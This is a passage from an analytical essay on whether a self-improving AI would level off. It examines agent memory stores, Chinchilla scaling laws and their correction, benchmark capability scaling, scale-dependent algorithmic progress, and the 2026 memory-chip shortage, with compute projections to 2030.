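All four improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its level without memory. *Hippo* (2026) and *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) report the same rise and fall in other memory systems. Both papers propose their own remedies, so their comparisons may be biased against rival systems, but their findings are consistent with the results of Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

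One remedy is to keep the original records instead of rewriting them. In one experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, agents that were free to do this were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. But original records pile up, and an agent that reads all of them will eventually run out of working memory.

Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks. One agent put its entire memory store into every prompt. Between task 2,000 and task 2,250, the store grew from about 259,000 tokens to 291,000, passing the model's input limit of 272,000, and the agent's success rate fell to zero and stayed there. Agents whose store was capped had no such collapse in 5,000 tasks. The agent that failed had been solving only 4% to 8% of its test tasks before that, and the researchers ran each set-up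 only once, so the experiment is better evidence about where the limit lies than about how useful the memory was.

An agent's performance does not have to decline as its memory store grows. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), an agent's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 52.4% as its stored experience grew from nothing to 1,000 tasks, with no marked decline. *MemGuard* (2026) found that agents with a growing store gradually overtook those without one over long series of tasks, including work on websites. The advantage was clearer when the system also saved the results of checks on its entries. So the decline seems to come from how agents manage their notes, and better management can at least postpone it.

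### Finding, trusting and updating

These experiments suggest that a store can keep growing, as long as there is disk space, without becoming more useful. Its usefulness levels off when the agent can no longer find the right entry, tell whether it is still correct, or keep the whole collection up to date.

Finding the right entry is hard, and a wrong one can worsen the agent's results. The agent in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* did best when it retrieved three entries for each task, and noticeably worse with five or ten from the same store. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule for repairing mistakes could improve results on the kind of task it came from but worsen them when the agent applied it everywhere.

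A correct entry may also go out of date before the agent reads it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks for which their earlier experience had gone out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves. When the experimenters replaced that experience with a written example in which the agent checked its result, success rose to 88%. The models copied the habit of checking, and did so in 84% of runs, up from 30%. That habit made the difference, and it would fit into a sentence or two of notes.

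*Agent Memory* found that some systems go through existing entries before merging or rewriting them, so adding each new piece of experience takes more resources as the store grows. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, entries beyond a moderate number brought very little improvement, while retrieval continued to take more resources.

The value of a memory store also depends on the model that reads it. *REM* (2026) gave the same stored experience to five coding agents. The experience helped the agents of middling ability but lowered the scores of the strongest by several percentage points. Most of these results come from a single run, but they fit the idea that advice helps a model less when it would have done well without it. If so, a self-improving AI could not assume that notes from earlier generations would keep helping its successors.

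### An agent with unlimited disk space

An agent with unlimited disk space and fixed weights could save all its experiments, mistakes and programs. At first this should help a lot, because the agent would stop repeating failed experiments and could reuse code that worked.

After some years, an AI system with fixed weights might have ten billion tokens of notes. If its working memory holds 131,072 tokens, it can read about one part in 76,000 of the notes at a time. It has to choose that part, and judge whether it chose well, using the same fixed weights. More disk space doesn't help with either. When Xiong and colleagues gave their driving agent increasingly large memory stores, with a reliable judge deciding what to keep, its performance gradually levelled off. The system described here would probably level off too, at a point that depends on how well it searches and checks its notes.

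*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a "memory scaling law" that relates an agent's performance to its experience, storage and compute. In the paper's illustrative curves, improvement continues past the usual limit if the resources for reading memory grow along with storage. The curves are synthetic, so this is still a hypothesis about how memory scales.

There is good reason to doubt that fixed weights must lead to a plateau. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine with fixed rules and an unlimited tape can carry out any computation that any other machine of this type can. An agent with fixed weights and an endless disk looks rather similar. If it writes and properly tests a program that solves a certain kind of equation, it can keep using that program without rereading the code, and could build further programs on top of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised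 its scores in much this way, by improving the code around an unchanged model.

So fixed weights don't impose a mathematical ceiling. But a real agent, unlike Turing's machine, makes mistakes and has limited time. It must think of useful programs, notice errors in them and find them again years later. If it has reliable tests, its library of programs could keep getting more useful for a long time. But the experiments with rewritten notes suggest that the agent may get worse when it has to rely on its own judgement.

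The premise that further gains take more resources gives little reason to expect an early plateau in external memory, because disk space is cheap and agents run into other problems long before they run out of it. It gives much more reason to expect one in weights and working memory, which need fast chips. An agent with unlimited disk space could easily save the 140 gigabytes of a new model, but it would still need the chips to train it.

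## What scaling laws say about levelling off

The argument for an early plateau assumes that each further gain in capability takes more memory, compute or data. Researchers test this by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. The curves support the assumption, but most show gains that shrink without ever stopping. They point to a plateau in one case, when better algorithms help only on larger computers.

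### The Chinchilla law and its correction

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, mostly to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of the team's three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

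L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. A/N^α is the part of the error due to too few weights, and B/D^β is the part due to too little text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight.

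The coefficients they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and rounding in the paper made the fit worse. The original coefficients implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the way they had trained Chinchilla. The corrected coefficients give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) checked how much the results depend on details of the analysis and confirmed the original advice to increase weights and text at about the same rate.

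### An error floor is not a ceiling on ability

E is usually interpreted as a measure of how unpredictable text is. Nobody can work out what comes after "My sister's name is" from those words alone, so even a perfect model would often get it wrong.

A model that reached this floor could be extremely capable. Suppose a text gives a very large number and then its prime factors. The number determines the factors, so they add nothing to E. But to predict them, a model would have to factor the number, which no existing computer can do if the number is large enough. Reaching the floor on text of this kind would therefore require far more than human ability.

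L is also an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a page of mathematics, a few tokens may determine whether the proof works, while hundreds of others are routine. A model could get much better at predicting the difficult tokens while L barely changed.

No one knows exactly where the floor, E, is either. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82. That difference is large, because the corrected formula puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor. E also depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a value from one study doesn't carry over to another.

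### Why 100 times the compute takes ten times the weights

Training compute, T, is roughly proportional to N × D, because training a model of this kind uses every weight for every token. For a given T, the error is lowest when shifting a little compute from weights to text, or back, would bring no improvement. This happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so N^α has to grow in step with D^β. Since D is proportional to T/N, it follows that

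N ∝ T^(β/(α+β)) ≈ T^0.51

The best model's number of weights and amount of training text both grow at very close to the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, the best model has about 10.6 times the weights and trains on about 9.4 times the text.

With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the best model would have about 740 billion weights and take up 1.5 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight, compared with Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes. With 10,000 times the compute, it would have nearly 8 trillion weights and take up 16 terabytes. The premise that further gains take more memory is therefore right, but the memory for one copy of the weights grows much more slowly than the compute. If the world's memory and computing power grew at the same rate, a single copy would take up a shrinking share of the memory.

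The rule shows how to train a model to a given error with the least compute, but developers may have reasons to depart from it. If they expect many users, they may train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data shifted the balance towards more weights.

The same formula shows that reductions in error shrink as compute grows. It gives Chinchilla an error of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.088, and another hundredfold lowers it by only 0.039, although the second increase takes 100 times as much additional compute. Each hundredfold removes about 56% of the remaining gap, so the error keeps falling but never reaches the floor.

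These figures assume that the curve continues far past the models used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and looked for alternative fits that were at least as good as the one from the standard procedure. They extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each series. For the same target error, the fits disagreed about the compute needed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

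Some of that disagreement arose because the standard procedure doesn't always find the best fit, but better fitting would not eliminate it. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but still differed by a factor of 75. A scaling law can therefore match every existing model closely and still poorly predict how much the next hundredfold increase in compute will improve performance.

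### Flat on one scale and steep on another

Most people follow AI progress through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, rather than through prediction error. Benchmark scores have to level off at 100%, and some level off lower because a few of the official answers are wrong.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale, and assumes that

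score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Since easy and hard benchmarks share one scale, researchers can continue to track progress after the easy ones have reached 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

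Capability on the ECI scale rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in compute adds about 6.5 points, or 4.5 per doubling, and use this slope to calibrate their model of self-improvement. A hundredfold increase would add about 30 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

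The table applies these figures to a model that starts at Chinchilla's size. The benchmark is invented, and the other columns assume that the trends continue.

| Training compute | Prediction error | Gain in ECI points | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 0 | 12% |
| 100× | 1.886 | 30 | 50% |
| 10,000× | 1.848 | 60 | 88% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.831 | 90 | 98% |

The last step in the ECI column is as large as the one before, although someone who saw only the last two benchmark scores might conclude that AI had nearly stopped improving.

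Progress looks even steeper when measured by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that steady gains in capability meant exponential gains in time horizon. One unit on their capability scale, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, multiplies the time horizon by about 40.

The ECI slope is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculated theirs across models from different developers and years. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer and use better algorithms, so some of the gain attributed to compute may come from algorithms. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. Their average slope, roughly converted to ECI points, is about 4 points per 2.7-fold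 rise in compute, compared with 6.5 for Cunningham and colleagues. The slopes also varied a lot between generations, at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 on the paper's own scale, and the researchers could not explain why the last was so low.

Neither slope implies a ceiling, but under both, steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would produce a steady rise in the ECI. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead, the ECI would keep rising, but the rise would slow sharply. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase in compute, going from one unit of compute to two adds 4.5 points, while going from ten units to eleven adds only 0.6.

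How much the extra points are worth is uncertain whichever scale is used. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether exponential growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will bring linear growth in new capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between. An extra 30 ECI points could matter little if they made a model slightly better at tasks it could already do, or a great deal if they allowed it to run a research project alone.

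### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Effective compute is a useful measure only if better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable. An algorithm that halves the compute needed should do so for both small and large models. If so, a self-improving AI could keep making progress on a fixed set of chips for as long as it could find better algorithms.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms improved training efficiency by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

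Most of the individual improvements gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Together they gave a factor of 7.9, including the change from LSTMs, a standard kind of language model before 2017, to the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, and the total was still below 100 at this scale.

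The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and found that the efficiency gap between the two widened as models got better. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But when they removed several improvements made since 2017 from the Transformer, its efficiency fell by about the same factor at every size.

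The Chinchilla result brought another gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use more of their extra compute for adding weights and less for training on more text. Following this advice wasted little compute on small models, but the waste grew as models got larger.

Extending these curves to the compute that developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the following gains.

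| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's advice | 352× |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| All the improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. For very small models, algorithms had improved by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years.

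These totals rely on extrapolating from much smaller models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Chinchilla is more than 2,000 times larger. A small error in the LSTM's curve would greatly change the factor of 352, and better settings might have made the LSTMs more efficient. The study also left out improvements in training data, except as estimates from other work, and it stopped at 2023. The widening gap measured in the experiments is better evidence than the projected size of that gap.

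The finding also changes what "algorithmic progress" means. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides many of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such models gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM because developers keep training them with more compute. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, they are about twice as efficient, and that advantage does not grow. An AI laboratory could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress without finding a new algorithm, and that progress would end when the laboratory's compute stopped growing.

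### A model with a ceiling at T²

In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues present a toy model of the most extreme version of this problem. The standard assumption is

C = A × T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is now the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed, C can grow for as long as A does. The toy model replaces this with

C = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them. Suppose that T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing, because the smaller of A and T is still 100. Capability has reached T², and no further research will raise it.

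In this model, a self-improving AI on fixed chips could keep finding better algorithms at an accelerating rate without becoming more capable. The plateau could also end quickly. If T doubles to 200, the ceiling rises to 40,000, and an AI that had already raised A to 1,000 could reach the new ceiling without any new research.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithms have favoured large scale so far, but they explain this differently. Developers expected to have much more compute each year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with it and had little reason to look for ones that make the most of limited compute. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

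The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this reply, because it suggests that people find large improvements at small scale when they look for them. Its contestants achieved a 33-fold speed-up, far more than one would expect from the history of small models up to 2023, although part of it came from using the chips more efficiently rather than from needing less calculation.

But the speedrun has a fixed target, so it shows how little compute is needed to reach a known level of performance, and is weak evidence of how far capability can rise on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an algorithm that works best at large scale may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a laboratory short of compute could test it and wrongly discard it.

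The historical record can't settle the matter, because compute grew throughout the period in which researchers developed these algorithms. A better test would be to give a research team, human or AI, a fixed training budget for several years and ask it to raise capability as far as possible. If the toy model is roughly right, progress should stall even while the team keeps finding good ideas. If Cunningham and colleagues' explanation is right, the team should turn to ideas that suit its budget and keep raising capability.

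### Adding memory without adding compute

In the Chinchilla law, adding weights also adds calculation. Some newer designs can add weights without a matching rise in calculation, which makes it possible to study the effect of extra memory by itself.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A normal language model has no simple way to look something up, so it needs several layers of calculation to recognise a familiar multi-token name each time the name appears. Engram adds a very large table of stored entries. The model uses the last few tokens to select entries and the wider context to determine how much weight to give them. It retrieves the same number of entries for each token however large the table is, so enlarging the table adds almost no calculation.

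In one experiment, the researchers kept a mixture-of-experts model's total number of weights and its compute fixed. They moved some of its spare weights, meaning those not used for a given token, from the experts into the memory table. Moving about 20% to 25% of them worked best, lowering the prediction error from 1.725 to 1.711 in the larger of two sets of models. Moving much more made the results worse. When nearly all the spare weights went to memory, the model lost too much of its ability to calculate, and the researchers concluded that memory could not replace computation in this setting.

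Another experiment enlarged the table from about 258,000 entries to 10 million while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The error fell along a power law, with no sign of levelling off. This is probably the nearest thing to a scaling law for memory alone. But as with compute, each further gain took a larger increase in memory than the last, and the experiment covered only a 40-fold range.

The table helped with more than recalling facts. A model with a table and 27 billion weights beat a model of the same size without one by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that looking up common phrases frees the model's early layers for other work.

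Engram also needs less of the most expensive hardware. The tokens alone determine which table entries the model will need, so a computer can fetch those entries from ordinary memory in advance. Fetching from a table of 100 billion weights this way slowed the model by less than 3%. A self-improving AI with plenty of ordinary memory but few advanced chips could therefore use some of that memory for a table, though it would still have to train the table. The entries are also short, fixed patterns, so they can't replace an agent's notes on past experiments.

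### Reinforcement learning and changes of method

The Chinchilla law covers models that learn by predicting text. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Prediction error is a poor measure of progress in this kind of training, because the aim is to solve the task. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", and would like AI companies to disclose how much compute they use for training after the text-prediction stage. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether gains from reinforcement learning shrink faster or more slowly than the Chinchilla law would suggest.

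Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. These models take more compute to run, so some of the compute needed shifted from training to use.

Reasoning models also show how a good trend can fail. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capabilities of leading models up to September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived just after that September. Over the longer record, their method detected a break in the trend at about April 2024, after which capability rose almost twice as fast. Reasoning models can't fully explain the break, because the first ones came several months later.

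A scaling law describes how performance changes as developers scale up an existing method, so it can't predict when someone will find a better one. This limitation matters especially for self-improving AI, whose purpose is to find better methods. In 2016, a researcher could have fitted an excellent scaling law to LSTMs and used it to estimate the compute needed to match the language models of 2023. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the estimate would have been several hundred times too high, because the Transformer appeared in 2017.

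## How fast memory chips and other hardware can grow

The argument for an early plateau depends on limits to both how fast the hardware supply can grow and how large it can ever get. Supply growth is already limited in 2026, most tightly for memory chips. The limit on total supply comes from physics and is too distant to matter much in the coming decades.

### Why memory fell behind calculation

Most AI chips keep model weights and caches in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips joined by vertical wires. Manufacturers put the stack beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon that links the two through thousands of short connections, so the processor can read data many times faster than from ordinary DRAM.

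How fast a chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it calculates. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's H200 chip with 141 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. To write one token for one user with the earlier 70-billion-weight model, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 29 milliseconds. The calculation takes about 140 billion operations, which a chip of this class can do in less than a fifth of a millisecond, so its calculating units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

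Serving many users at once wastes less, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole group. But in this example the weights leave only one gigabyte free for the users' caches. Training is less affected because it processes many tokens together. A memory shortage therefore hurts a company most if it wants to run many AI researchers at once.

A faster processor doesn't help a program that has to wait for data from DRAM. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995, when processors were improving much faster than DRAM. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap had kept widening. Over 20 years, the peak speed of server chips rose 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold.

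Processor speed has grown faster than memory has improved, partly because of design choices. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers of AI chips concentrated on peak speed, often at the expense of the memory system. Designers also raised peak speed more than tenfold by having chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Physical limits account for the rest of the gap. A processor gets faster when its transistors shrink, but a DRAM capacitor must still hold enough charge to be read, and all the data has to pass through a limited number of connections at the processor's edge.

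### Slow growth per chip, fast growth in total

Gholami and colleagues found that memory per chip doubled every two years, while Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, with data up to 2023, found that it doubled every four. Growth has been faster since then. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, has 80 gigabytes, while the B300 of 2025 has 288.

Totals for the whole industry look very different, because companies have been buying many more chips each year as well as better ones.

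| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity of one chip, to 2023 | 19% | 4 years | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth of one chip, to 2023 | 19% | 4 years | Epoch AI |
| Computing speed of one chip, with 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 | 4.1-fold | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | Epoch AI |
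| Computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Epoch AI |

The last two rows measure different things. The 3.3-fold figure is growth in the total stock of AI chips, and it includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. The 2.5-fold figure, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates to 29 October 2026, is growth in the capacity added each quarter. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will eventually slow to match it. Some signs suggest that growth in additions is slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

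The table also shows that, surprisingly, total memory bandwidth has grown faster than total computing capacity. The memory wall applies to individual chips, and the industry has partly got round it by attaching more HBM to each processor. It could do this only by taking a growing share of the world's memory production, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

Production is growing slowly. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* (11 November 2026) gives figures from the research firm Counterpoint. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments were up only about 4%. It is unclear whether the 4% covers a year or one quarter; if one quarter, shipments are growing at about 17% a year. Either way, buyers were paying four times as much per bit as a year before, or slightly more.

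### The memory shortage of 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck in late 2024 was advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. As the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging lines in 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce instead. By the second half of that year, the four largest American designers of AI chips were consuming nearly all of it. By the end of the year, memory made up about two-thirds of their component spending, up from half at the start of 2024.

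Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three were effectively sold out. They can make more by converting production of ordinary DRAM, but this reduces the world's total supply of memory, measured in bits. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) per bit as DDR5, the current kind of ordinary DRAM.

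The shortage then spread to other users of memory. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American carmakers, retailers and medical device makers asking the government for help in June. It also cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. One buyer can greatly affect a market this concentrated. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or roughly 40% of world output.

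Executives at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have said that a memory shortage is holding AI back. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Semafor that the scarce resource was memory chips for now but would "probably be something else tomorrow" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). The following month, Business Insider's *Google Deepmind CEO says the memory shortage is creating an AI 'choke point'* (Chandonnet, 2026) reported his warning. The news aggregator Ground News quotes him telling CNBC that "you need a lot of chips to be able to experiment on new ideas", which is the premise that AI research depends on compute for experiments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also named memory as the current bottleneck and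 said that it had been power in the past.

Memory prices showed no sign of easing by November. *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, an article on the Russian technology site MegaObzor, cites figures from the research firm TrendForce that put third-quarter DRAM revenue at more than $192.6 billion, up 24.5% on the previous quarter. For comparison, CSIS puts sales of all memory in the whole of 2024 at $165 billion. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, although long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half the memory that cloud companies buy.

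Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. In May, Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027. On 28 October, SK Hynix said in its third-quarter results that it expected demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. SK Hynix has an interest in saying so, because customers who expect a shortage sign long contracts at high prices. Customers do seem to be signing them, and Root.cz reports that such contracts cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to *記憶體短缺至2030年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, 14 technology companies have booked all of SK Hynix's output up to 2029. The reports conflict, but according to both, most of the company's planned output for 2027 and 2028 already has a buyer.

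High prices don't bring more memory quickly because new factories are expensive and slow to build. CSIS puts the cost of one at $15 billion to $20 billion. According to HK01, it takes three to five years to get from breaking ground to mass production, since the company has to put up the building, install the equipment and then adjust the process until enough of the chips work. SK Hynix's large new sites in South Korea will reach mass production in 2028 at the earliest, and Root.cz mentions another plant, costing $13 billion, that will open in 2030. The consultancy Deloitte doesn't expect the industry's new supply until 2029 or 2030.

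### When memory holds back computing capacity

These rates make it possible to estimate when memory would start to limit growth in AI computing. The calculation needs five assumptions.

1. AI takes 70% of the world's memory in 2026. This is the figure for all data centres, so it is too high for AI alone.
2. With enough memory, the computing capacity added each year would keep growing 2.5-fold.
3. Memory output grows by 20% a year, a little faster than the shipment figures suggest.
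4. Each unit of computing capacity needs as much memory as it does now, in the same mix of HBM and ordinary DRAM.
5. AI companies can outbid every other buyer, until they are taking all the memory there is.

If s is AI's present share, g the yearly growth factor of new computing capacity and d that of memory output, AI takes the whole supply after

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g/d) = ln(1/0.7) / ln(2.5/1.2) ≈ 0.5 years

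After that, the capacity added each year could grow only as fast as memory output, by 20% a year.

The first and fourth assumptions are the easiest to dispute. AI's true share might be half the assumed figure, and designers might find ways to use less memory per unit of computing. At the long-run rates Gholami and colleagues measured for single chips, memory per unit of computing speed fell about 18% a year. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

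| AI's share of memory in 2026 | Memory needed per unit of computing | Time until AI takes it all | Growth in yearly additions after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Stays the same | 6 months | 20% a year |
| 70% | Falls 18% a year | 8 months | 47% a year |
| 35% | Stays the same | 17 months | 20% a year |
| 35% | Falls 18% a year | 2 years | 47% a year |

Memory becomes the limit somewhere between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2028. New factories would hardly change the date. If memory output grew by 50% a year instead of 20%, the earliest case would move from six months after the middle of 2026 to eight months after. New factories matter much more once memory is the limit, because yearly additions could then grow by 50% a year too.

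The limit starts to matter before AI takes the whole supply, because prices rise as soon as buyers have to outbid one another. At this stage, one would expect a fourfold rise in the price of DRAM.

Capacity would not level off in any of these cases, because companies would still add more each year than the year before, though much less than on the present trend. Growth in computing capacity may also understate growth in what the chips can do. Epoch AI estimated on 18 November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold, so AI companies were getting considerably more work from each unit of computing than a year earlier.

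### Power, money and the outlook to 2030

If memory became plentiful, power or money would probably become the limit instead. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the power needs and hardware costs of the leading AI supercomputers both doubled every year from 2019 to 2025.

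In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

The leading laboratories can grow faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that two companies starting with a 20% share and growing at OpenAI's rate would have about 80% of the total within five years. Once they can't increase their share any further, they can grow no faster than the industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling investment every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if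 AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

In 2024, before the memory shortage, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a developer could probably do a training run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits. Its newer figures allow a rough projection of the world's total computing. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, two-thirds of them in that year. Suppose that no chips wear out, and that the amount of computing added each year grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and then follows one of three paths. Suppose too that investment is $1 trillion in 2026, that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, and that power per unit of computing keeps falling by a quarter a year, as it has at OpenAI.

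| Yearly additions after 2026 | World total at the end of 2030, in H100s | Multiple of 2025 | Power needed | Investment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 2.2 billion | 108× | 570 gigawatts | $14 trillion |
| Grow 47% a year | 435 million | 22× | 115 gigawatts | $1.6 trillion |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 187 million | 9× | 50 gigawatts | $0.35 trillion |

The first path looks out of reach without an economic transformation. It would need more electricity than the United States now uses on average, and investment equal to roughly an eighth of world output. The memory supply would allow the second path if designers keep finding ways to use less memory, and its power use and cost are within reason.

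The world's computing grows ninefold even on the third path, where the industry stops expanding, so a stall in hardware investment would take several years to fully stop hardware growth. If the largest training runs grew ninefold too, they would gain about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use and before any improvement in algorithms. This is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The second path would add about 20 points and the first about 31. Using the lower slope from Meta's Llama models would reduce all three gains by nearly 40%.

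### How AI could raise the supply

All these projections assume that people keep designing chips and building factories at about their present pace. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) analyses what happens if AI takes over more of that work, and distinguishes three feedback loops.

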